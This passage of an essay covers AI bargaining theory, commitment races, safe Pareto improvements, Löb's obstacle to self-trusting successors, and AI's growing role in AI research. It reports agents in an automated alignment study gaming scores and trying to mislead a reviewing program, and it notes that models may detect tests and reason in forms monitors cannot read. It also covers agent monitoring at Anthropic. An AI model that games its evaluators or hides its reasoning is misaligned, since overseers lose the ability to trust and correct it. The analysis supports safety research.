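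Dai answered with a case in which B can safely refuse. A, B and C each own a third of the universe. If A and B join forces, they can destroy C and take its share. Otherwise there is a stalemate. For simplicity, C can't join with anyone. B keeps its third by doing nothing, so it will turn down a coin flip worth only 10 per cent to it.

But A and B could agree on fixed shares. An even split would give B 50 per cent, and the Nash solution would give it about 48.5 per cent because B is more cautious than A. Either division would be far better for both parties than a third. So the coin flip is a bad rule in this case, but Christiano's broader claim still holds, because any sensible division would capture nearly all the gains.

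The case becomes much harder if C can bargain too. When A and B agree on half each, C can offer B 60 per cent and keep 40, which is better for C than being destroyed. A can then offer C 50, and the counteroffers can continue without end. No division is stable, so the outcome depends heavily on which AIs make a binding agreement first. Neither rule addresses the moral question of whether an AI should help to destroy C at all.

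Christiano said that Dai's examples barely raised his estimate of the losses. Dai worried more generally that an AI with one approved way of merging would be fragile, because nobody could know whether that way would be good enough to win a race lasting 100 years, or whether other AIs could exploit it. Christiano didn't intend to write down a fixed list of acceptable deals. He wanted an argument that people's current understanding of bargaining would put their AIs at a serious disadvantage. The best candidate for such an argument appeared two years later.

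### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents may rush into binding commitments before they have thought enough, with disastrous results. The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, shown below with payoffs from an example in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver dares |
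|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3 each | 1 for you, 5 for the other |
| You dare | 5 for you, 1 for the other | −9 each |

If you visibly throw out your steering wheel in a game of chicken, the other driver will swerve, because swerving gives them 1 and crashing gives them −9. An AI could do something similar by rewriting its own code so that it can't accept less than 80 per cent of a disputed resource.

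An agent can be first without acting earlier in time. Suppose B can work out what A will do by studying A's code. If B thinks for an hour, it discovers that A will certainly dare, so its best response is to swerve. A stopped thinking after a minute, knowing that B would reason this way, and does better because it thought less. Kokotajlo's post calls agents that care only about expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to anyone who makes a credible threat. Such an agent can lose by learning about its opponent, and it gains by making sure its opponent learns about it.

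The incentive to commit disappears if the other driver is likely enough to have committed already. Suppose the other driver has committed to daring with probability *q*, and that both drivers will swerve if neither has committed. Committing is then worth −9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) and waiting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), so committing is better when *q* is below 1/6. If both drivers reason like this and correctly estimate each other's probability of committing, each commits one time in six and they crash one time in 36. That would be a terrible rate for wars between powerful AIs. The rate could be much higher between AIs that had never met, since they would have little evidence about how likely the other was to commit.

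Bargaining can end badly even when neither side is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. When they meet many years later, they get locked into all-out war. If they were dividing the 100 units described earlier, A would insist on 50 and B on about 67. These demands add up to 117, so each would regard the other as the aggressor.

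Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only foolish agents would get caught in such races, and that sensible ones would follow his policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. This policy works well against greed but does harm when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If B thinks A deserves 33 units and A insists on 50, B has to refuse at least a third of the time to keep A from gaining by insisting. Unless A backs down, about a third of their negotiations will end with nothing for either.

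DiGiovanni also objects that a refusal policy deters only those who know about it before they commit. The other party may already have committed, expecting you to give in. That was a reasonable bet at the time, even though both of you now lose by it. Yudkowsky agreed in a later comment that there is a basic structural problem here that he doesn't know how to resolve. He had meant only to describe what a solution would have to look like.

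Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic despite all this. He expects AIs to handle commitments at least as well as humans do, and humans mostly manage to live together, but he thinks the remaining risk is large enough to make the problem one of his main priorities. Dai is less optimistic, because AIs that learn about threats from people may become as bad at dealing with them as people are. He points out that many people give in to empty threats and that governments often negotiate with terrorists.

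### Making failure cheaper

Some researchers try to limit the damage when bargaining fails, which doesn't require a theory of fairness. Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of this approach in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. He then worked at the Center, which tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. He and Vincent Conitzer later developed a general theory of what they called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is safe if this remains true however the parties would otherwise have bargained.

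*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives two main examples. In one, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. In the other, an AI gives its successor a surrogate goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than its real goal. Suppose the surrogate goal is to preserve some blue tiles in a warehouse. Anyone who wants to extort something from the successor will do slightly better by threatening the tiles than by threatening the people it serves. The successor gives in as often as before, but when it refuses and the other party carries out the threat, that party breaks tiles instead of harming people.

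The game of Chicken shows why a safe improvement can succeed where an ordinary agreement fails. Suppose each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, and so expects to get 5. They can't both be right, but neither has any reason to revise that expectation, so neither will accept a compromise worth 4.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld gave the second driver an extra option, conceding, which is worth 8 to the first driver and nothing to the second. The second driver would never choose this alone, because swerving is always better. But the first driver can promise to pay back some of the 8. Both drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, having bound themselves in advance to do the following:

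| What the slips say | Original payoffs (first, second) | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |

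Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Daring is still better than swerving only if the other driver's chance of daring is below 1/6. If both drivers write what they would have done in the original game, neither can end up worse off. Even the most stubborn driver, who confidently expects to win 5, still expects 5 and so has no reason to refuse.

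*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies parties that submit programs able to read each other's code. It proposes renegotiation programs, which first bargain as their owners intended. If the result is a conflict and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes outcomes that would be better for both, and they adopt one if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions, each party prefers to use such a program. DiGiovanni reports that no party then does worse than if it had given in completely.

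An outsider may be able to use the same reasoning. Suppose you can choose whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive 5 dollars each. You can't be sure which is better for them without predicting how they would play. But *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes cases where you can tell that one game will turn out better than another without such a prediction. Comparisons of this kind could help someone who designs rules for negotiation between AIs.

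### What the parties would have done

The guarantee compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. An AI may demand more if it knows that failed bargaining will lead only to a simulated war instead of a real one. The other side could then lose more from the higher demands than it gains from the less destructive conflict.

The payments in the Chicken example deal with this inside the game by making winning less attractive to the same degree that they make crashing less painful. They don't control how the drivers prepared for the game. An AI that developed expecting its conflicts to do little damage may have become a tougher negotiator years earlier, and it is hard to say what it would have been like otherwise.

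DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that a cautious party might insist on. The first is that your AI demands the same whether or not mine joins the arrangement, and the second is that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that mine wouldn't join. Suppose your AI demands 60 per cent whether or not mine joins, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known beforehand that mine wouldn't. It meets only the first condition. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which condition parties should require and how to define either one exactly.

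Even a clear definition might be hard to apply. If your AI were a short program, mine could run it on a made-up input in which I refuse to take part, and see what it demands. A large neural network is harder to test this way, because its output may depend on whether it detects the test. We might also disagree, however much computing power we had, about which changes to its situation make a fair comparison. For example, we could imagine that it learned this morning that I had refused, or that nobody had ever invented these arrangements.

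The parties may also disagree about which improvement to use. In the Chicken example, the first driver could propose a version that raised all its own payoffs by 2 and left the second driver's unchanged. That would still be a safe Pareto improvement, but the second driver would probably prefer the version in the table. They would then be bargaining again, over how to divide the benefits of not fighting.

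Safe improvements therefore replace the question of what is fair with the question of what each party would otherwise have done. This is progress, because parties who disagree about fairness can often agree on the second question. But somebody still has to answer part of the philosophical problem before the arrangement can work.

### What language models can do

Several of these proposals need AIs that can read each other's code accurately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Each language model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative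 class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

Newer models would presumably do better, but the task was fairly easy, because an opponent that always cooperates is simpler to reason about than one that is reading your code while you read its code. Getting one program in eight wrong would be a serious weakness in an arrangement that depends on checking what the other side would have done.

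Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run. Before each new stage, the agents could study their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and one in which players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense. They told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

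The agents allowed to deceive attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that readable code leaves less room for tricks. But both games have an obvious cooperative outcome that treats the players alike. The agents never faced an opponent that sincerely believed in a different theory of fairness, so the experiment provides little evidence about the kind of war Kokotajlo described.

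Researchers can replace testing with proof when programs are small enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) starts from a library of eight programs that read one another's code and proves the outcome for every pair. The researchers wrote some of the proofs by hand, generated others with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, and verified them with the proof checker Lean. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assumed this degree of certainty, but nobody can yet prove such things about a large neural network.

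There is less evidence about whether current models would think of a safe improvement or accidentally rule one out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop at which outside researchers stressed the value of testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes possible tests, such as checking whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. In the April agenda, DiGiovanni wrote that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even when given a lot of background material. He called this evidence anecdotal, and models have improved since.

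### When early work helps

A reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but he worries that an AI or its developers may do something earlier that prevents it. Suppose that, as an ordinary safety measure, a company forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The company could add an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is available to ask, but the AI would then have to judge when the exception applied, which creates a different risk.

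Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, asked more generally when people should work on reducing conflict between AIs separately from alignment. They argued that this is worthwhile only if AIs would sometimes get into conflicts that are bad even by their own standards, and alignment either wouldn't prevent those conflicts or isn't needed to reduce them. If aligned AIs would always avoid disastrous conflicts, and nothing could be done about unaligned AIs, people should just work on alignment.

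Clifton and colleagues described several ways in which aligned AIs could still fight wars that nobody wanted. The AIs' designers may have locked in an architecture that prevents them from making credible promises or revealing private information safely. The AIs may unintentionally corrupt the preferences of the people they consult. Or a catastrophe may leave those people unable to correct a misunderstanding. More credible promises and more honest disclosure would prevent some conflicts, but not those caused by incompatible commitments or by a desire to hurt the other side. For unaligned AIs, they suggested changing early training so that the AIs are less likely to become spiteful or fond of risk, even if nobody manages to give them good values.

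This analysis identifies ways early work could matter but doesn't show that any of them is likely. Clifton and colleagues acknowledged that the real disagreements are probably about quantities, such as how often conflicts would happen and how much a given intervention would help compared with more work on alignment.

### Deals that have to be early

Waiting can make some agreements impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people will make only while they don't know who will end up better off, much as an insurer will cover a house only before it burns down.

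In the main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of using AI to gain a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1. If both value resources logarithmically, each would consider this gamble as good as a guaranteed $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 1}=100$ units. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. A side would prefer racing to an even split only if its chance of winning exceeded about 92 per cent.

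The arithmetic is the same as in Dai's objection to the coin flip, and the result depends just as much on attitudes to risk. A country that valued resources linearly would put the gamble at 5,000.5 units and narrowly refuse the deal. The agreement would also have to hold when one side could profit by breaking it. Forethought suggests that both countries could grow at matching rates so that neither can win in one move, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms, though it is unsure whether any of this would work and is only more hopeful than not.

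Individuals could make early deals too. Suppose Ava would care much more about having resources if objective moral truths turned out to exist, while Ben would want them equally either way. They could agree that Ben pays Ava if a trusted future AI concludes that such truths exist, and that Ava pays Ben if it concludes they don't. But people may regret such agreements because they didn't understand what they were giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for shares in the national wealth, and most of them quickly sold theirs for trivial sums.

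Forethought therefore considers safeguards, including a test of understanding and a clause that lets a wiser future model void a deal that was unwise when the parties made it. Another is a limit on how much anyone can stake, perhaps 10 per cent of their eventual resources. The limit seems the most dependable, because it reduces the damage from a mistake even if nobody recognises it. But it would rule out the deal between the great powers, which Forethought considers the most valuable.

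### What can wait

More than seventy years after Nash, people still don't agree on how to divide a surplus, and they can probably leave that question open for longer. In the cases above, the reasonable rules give results much closer to each other than to the result of a war, so an AI that picked the wrong rule but stayed flexible would lose only a modest amount. Christiano's confidence in simple mechanisms looks justified for parties that want a deal and haven't yet made binding commitments.

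The urgent task is to keep AIs from binding themselves to demands, or to a particular theory of fairness, before they have protection against incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. He has suggested leaving most of the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs and concentrating on getting such protections in place in time. Training against spite also has to happen early, and so does any agreement between great powers that depends on neither knowing which will win.

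Most of this is engineering and diplomacy, but one philosophical question also has to be answered early. Parties can't rely on a safe improvement until they share a workable account of what each would have done without it. Both sides must accept the account and be able to check it, but it needn't be the final truth about such comparisons. The AIs need this account before they settle on their demands, because afterwards each side will favour whichever account suits the demands it has made.

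## Self-improvement and successors

Dai's second example was self-improvement, where rival AIs adopt better components that are incompatible with the method keeping your AI aligned. Suppose the method depends on people reading the AI's reasoning in English. Rivals then discover that AIs think much faster in strings of numbers that nobody can interpret. Your AI can keep writing in English and fall behind, or it can switch and leave you with no way to tell whether its values have changed.

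Part of this problem is ordinary engineering. The philosophical part is deciding which changes would leave an AI's values intact. A faster chip obviously would, but a new way of forming concepts might not, because the AI could come to understand "harm" or "consent" slightly differently. People have no agreed test for whether such a difference matters.

### Aligning one technique at a time

Christiano's answer was to keep alignment techniques up to date with AI research. For each line of research that might produce powerful AI, he wanted a general method for turning its hardware, models and training algorithms into a benign AI that could compete with whatever else the research produced. He hoped that this extra work would grow more slowly than the research. If a project takes 100 units of work and aligning its product takes 10, the overhead is 10 per cent. If the project grows a hundredfold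 and the alignment work only tenfold, the overhead falls to 1 per cent.

He planned to get technique A working, then technique B, then both together, starting with the combinations that people seemed likely to use. When rivals adopted a new component, your AI would have to wait only until someone had worked out an aligned version of it.

Dai objected that having a recipe for aligning technique A and another for technique B doesn't guarantee a recipe for aligning the two combined. Someone might combine them into a more efficient unaligned AI that no aligned AI could match with a reasonable amount of resources. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Dai thought a meaningful guarantee would require treating all the AI research in the world as one big project.

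Christiano expected that people who could handle two things separately could often handle them together, though he was certain that some interactions would cause new problems. He admitted that the plan had little chance without new abstractions. He also didn't know how much more an aligned AI would cost to run, and found both 0.1 per cent and 1,000 per cent quite plausible.

Another participant described how the plan might fail within ten years. People would make aligned versions of many algorithms, but each would be weaker than the original because it left out something that made the original powerful. They would add the missing part, find another one missing, and eventually see good reasons to think this would never end. Nearly ten years later, nobody has shown that it would never end or found a general recipe for making aligned versions. AI companies do something like what Christiano described,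 training each new model to behave well as it appears, but without the guarantees he hoped for.

### Why a proof-based agent can't approve its equal

MIRI's researchers studied a simpler version of the problem, with no rivals and no deadline. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for an agent that would approve building another agent very like itself, which would approve building another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

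Suppose that an agent reasons in a formal system *T*, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that will run on better hardware and follow the same rule. To approve it, the agent reasons as follows:

1. It needs a proof in *T* that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will think of actions that it hasn't thought of.
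3. It does know that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe.
4. So it needs to prove in *T*, for every action, that if *T* proves the action safe, then the action really is safe.

The last step looks harmless, since anyone who relies on *T* presumably believes that what it proves is true. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system can't say this about itself in general. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "*T* proves the statement $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is that

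$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where the symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer. If the agent could complete the last step for every action, *T* would prove that every action is safe, including setting fire to the laboratory. If *T* also proves that setting fire to the laboratory is not safe, *T* contradicts itself. A consistent system therefore can't supply the proof that the agent needs.

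The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that if *T* proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Now add to *T* the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged system proves that *T* doesn't prove $\varphi$, and therefore that adding the assumption creates no contradiction. The enlarged system thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since assuming that $\varphi$ is false leads to a contradiction in *T*, *T* proves $\varphi$.

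The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ extend $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. Each generation can prove less than the one before. An agent could start with $T_{100}$, but it would still run out of these systems after 100 successors. An AI that wants to become more intelligent also shouldn't have to accept weaker mathematics every time it improves its hardware.

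### Ways round the obstacle

The obstacle arises because the agent demands proof. People trust equally clever colleagues without proving anything about them. Yudkowsky wanted a much stronger guarantee because he expected an AI to modify itself a billion times. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its values, the AI has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping them intact through a million changes and practically no chance through a billion. If it makes only ten large changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its values, it has a 99 per cent chance of keeping them intact.

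A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested that each agent could refuse to build any successor that doesn't follow the same rule, but recognised that the agents could then never improve their basic logic. The argument also has a gap, because the first agent can prove that its successors will follow the rule but not that following the rule is safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made some progress themselves. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they gave two constructions in which an endless series of agents can each justify activating the next, and none of them falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper's own suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

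Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* recently revived the idea that a program should have to supply a proof with every change it makes to itself. Amin thinks progress in software verification and language models makes this worth another look. The approach avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem if the proof checker never changes, because the program never has to prove that its own checker is sound. But people have to decide in advance what the checker should require, and if their definition of safety is wrong, every later version of the program will satisfy the wrong definition.

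Other researchers looked for reasoning that doesn't depend on proofs. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares set out what they called the Vingean principle. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises it, an agent has to reason abstractly about smarter successors, because if it could predict their actions in detail it would already be as smart as they are. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched for them and had good reason to believe its moves were aimed at winning. Fallenstein and Soares conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they studied proofs because these seemed to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

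Replacing proof with belief doesn't automatically avoid this obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it affects most standard models of knowledge and belief once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. These models assume that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes everything its logic proves, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. Together, these assumptions imply Löb's theorem, so a logic that avoids the theorem must weaken or drop at least one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics* offers two such logics that still describe something like human knowledge.

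Probabilities seem more promising. Logical induction, an algorithm that MIRI researchers published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and it learns to expect its own later probabilities to be accurate. A proof system can't trust itself in this way. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that weighs heuristic arguments, which later arguments can overturn. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to stop such a reasoner from trusting itself, but nobody can say much more until it is clearer how one would work.

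*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves two results about agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an earlier version of an agent trusts a later version if it wouldn't prefer to modify that later version. The first result concerns an updateless agent that chooses a complete plan at the outset. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another in which it only appears to do so and then behaves exactly as the rewritten agent would have. If the outcome depends only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting itself.

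The first result isn't very useful, because an agent that has already decided everything has no later decisions to trust. The second result is about an agent that decides one step at a time, which is more realistic but creates a new difficulty. In one example, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks it again. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability *q*, it expects 10*q* dollars from green and 5(1 − *q*) from red. It will choose red whenever *q* is below 1/3, even though it would get 10 dollars by choosing green both times.

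Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself, so Demski and colleagues had to rule this case out with what they called "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then explored weaker assumptions, but thought that results of this kind were still far from offering much practical advice.

Two of their other assumptions would also be hard to meet in practice. They assumed that a change to the agent always has exactly the intended effect, but nobody who trains a neural network knows exactly what the training will produce. They also assumed that nobody rewards or punishes an agent for how it thinks, but customers or regulators would do so by insisting on readable reasoning.

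### How much AIs now contribute to building AIs

No leading AI company builds agents that act only on proofs, but AIs increasingly help to make other AIs. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

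The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least level 3, but none had reached level 5. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

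Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It measures how people and AIs divide the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, all of it would get done about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since people still have to supervise.

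People are already struggling to keep up with supervising AI's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of this code had become the bottleneck. If a program used to take four days to write and one to review, writing it instantly would make the whole job only five times as fast. Going faster than that requires reviewing less or letting AIs do some of the reviewing.

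Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examines every action before it is carried out, and in August it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of those. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot.

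Judging what the models can do is also difficult. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, examined Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

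None of this shows that AIs will soon build their successors without help. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible: progress levels off, AIs do more and more of the work while people choose the direction, or AIs take over the whole process. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts at a July 2025 workshop expected automated research to speed up AI development dramatically, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

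### AIs that work on alignment

Christiano's plan requires alignment research to keep up with research on making AIs more capable, and AIs might help with both. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AIs could find ways to correct ten known faults in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

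For each fault, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, which they never saw.

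A method's score on each test was the percentage of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent scored 50. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, so that a method couldn't do well overall if it neglected one of them. Scores of 80 and 20 on two tests give 40, while scores of 100 and 0 give zero. They also rejected methods that significantly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

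The best-scoring method for each fault also improved the model's result on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the original, and mostly to longer simulated conversations. This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements, at least in small models.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a direct comparison, because each human had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. In a separate experiment, starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference to their performance.

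A monitor that read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the agents weren't strongly trying to avoid detection. The monitor would also be much less useful if the agents reasoned in a form that nobody could read.

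The experiment closest to the successor problem used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

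Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, so the result doesn't show that the two versions are almost equally well aligned in general. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also had to reject any solution that significantly worsened one fault while correcting another, because alignment methods can interfere with each other. For example, training a model to respond more consistently can strengthen bad tendencies it already has. Dai worried about the same kind of difficulty, but in combinations of more powerful techniques rather than of remedies.

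### Would an AI hold back?

The difficulty of aligning successors also gives AIs a reason not to build them. An AI that isn't sure a more capable version of itself would keep its goals may do better to stay as it is. This applies to a paperclip maximiser as much as to an aligned AI, because neither benefits from a more capable successor that pursues a different goal. If AIs generally reasoned this way, self-improvement might stop or slow down without anyone enforcing a pause.

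Competition can override this caution. Suppose that two AIs each control 50 units of resources. If only one improves itself, its successor will end up with 90 units and the other AI with 10. If both do, their successors will have 50 each. Let *p* be the probability that a successor keeps the values of the AI that built it, and suppose that each AI sees no value in resources controlled by anything with different values. Your AI then faces these expected payoffs:

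| | Rival holds back | Rival improves |
|---|---|---|
| Your AI holds back | 50 | 10 |
| Your AI improves | 90*p* | 50*p* |

If *p* is below 20 per cent, each AI does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If *p* is between 20 and about 56 per cent, each does best by doing the same as the other. Both can safely hold back if each can verify that the other is doing so, but if either expects the other to improve, both will. Above about 56 per cent, each does better by improving, whatever the other does, and verification isn't enough without enforcement.

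These invented figures illustrate how partial progress on alignment could make things worse. With *p* at 40 per cent, two AIs that can verify each other's restraint keep 50 units each. If better methods raise *p* to 60 per cent, both will improve themselves unless something stops them, and each can expect only 30 units. They do as well as before only if *p* reaches 100 per cent.

The argument for restraint also assumes that AIs care about the long-term future and make these decisions themselves. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has no reason to care what its successor values. Companies currently decide when to train the next model, and they face competitive pressure too. The Next Web reported that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AIs. Verification would help companies in the same way it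 helps the two AIs in the middle range of the example, but it wouldn't stop a company that expected to gain by going ahead anyway.

### What the early theory settled and what it missed

Löb's theorem means that an agent, however intelligent, can't approve an equally strong successor by proving that everything their shared system proves is true. This was useful to learn early, because requiring a proof for every change is an obvious way to try to make self-modification safe. The Vingean principle still applies to any company that wants to use a model cleverer than the people who check it.

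But the early theory assumed that the first agent knew its own goal and could write the same goal into its successor. The remaining difficulty was whether the agent could trust its successor's reasoning. In practice, people can't yet reliably read a neural network's values from its internal structure, so they can't be sure what values a new model has, even if it reasons perfectly. They rely mostly on tests, and the problems that have come up include agents that game the tests and human reviewers who can't keep up.

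MIRI's researchers did give values some attention. Besides the question of how to trust a smarter agent, *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists two open problems about successors: how a successor can learn the goals of a less intelligent and inconsistent predecessor, and how to make it accept correction. These two are much closer to what companies now struggle with. So people did foresee that AIs would help build other AIs and that values might get lost on the way, but their most precise work was not on the part that became urgent.

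Tests also leave out the philosophical part of Dai's example. Chen and colleagues' agents could correct deception because someone had already decided what counts as deception and written tests for it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a successor treats an irreversible bet wisely, or whether its new understanding of "harm" is an improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their agents have no target when a fault is unknown or has no test. They suggested training a model on past generations of AIs to predict the next generation's new faults. Such a model could learn only from faults people had recognised. If an earlier generation had a bad attitude to irreversible bets and nobody noticed, the training data would record it as a success.

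## Whether AIs can do the philosophy when it is needed

Nobody can test an AI's answers about population ethics or fair bargains the way Chen and colleagues tested for deception. But if AIs turn out to be good at such questions anyway, foreseeing the questions matters much less, because an AI could work out an answer when someone needed one. Dai thinks relying on this would be risky. Rohin Shah was more hopeful, and the two argued about it in February 2019 in the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*.

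### Whether AI widens the gap

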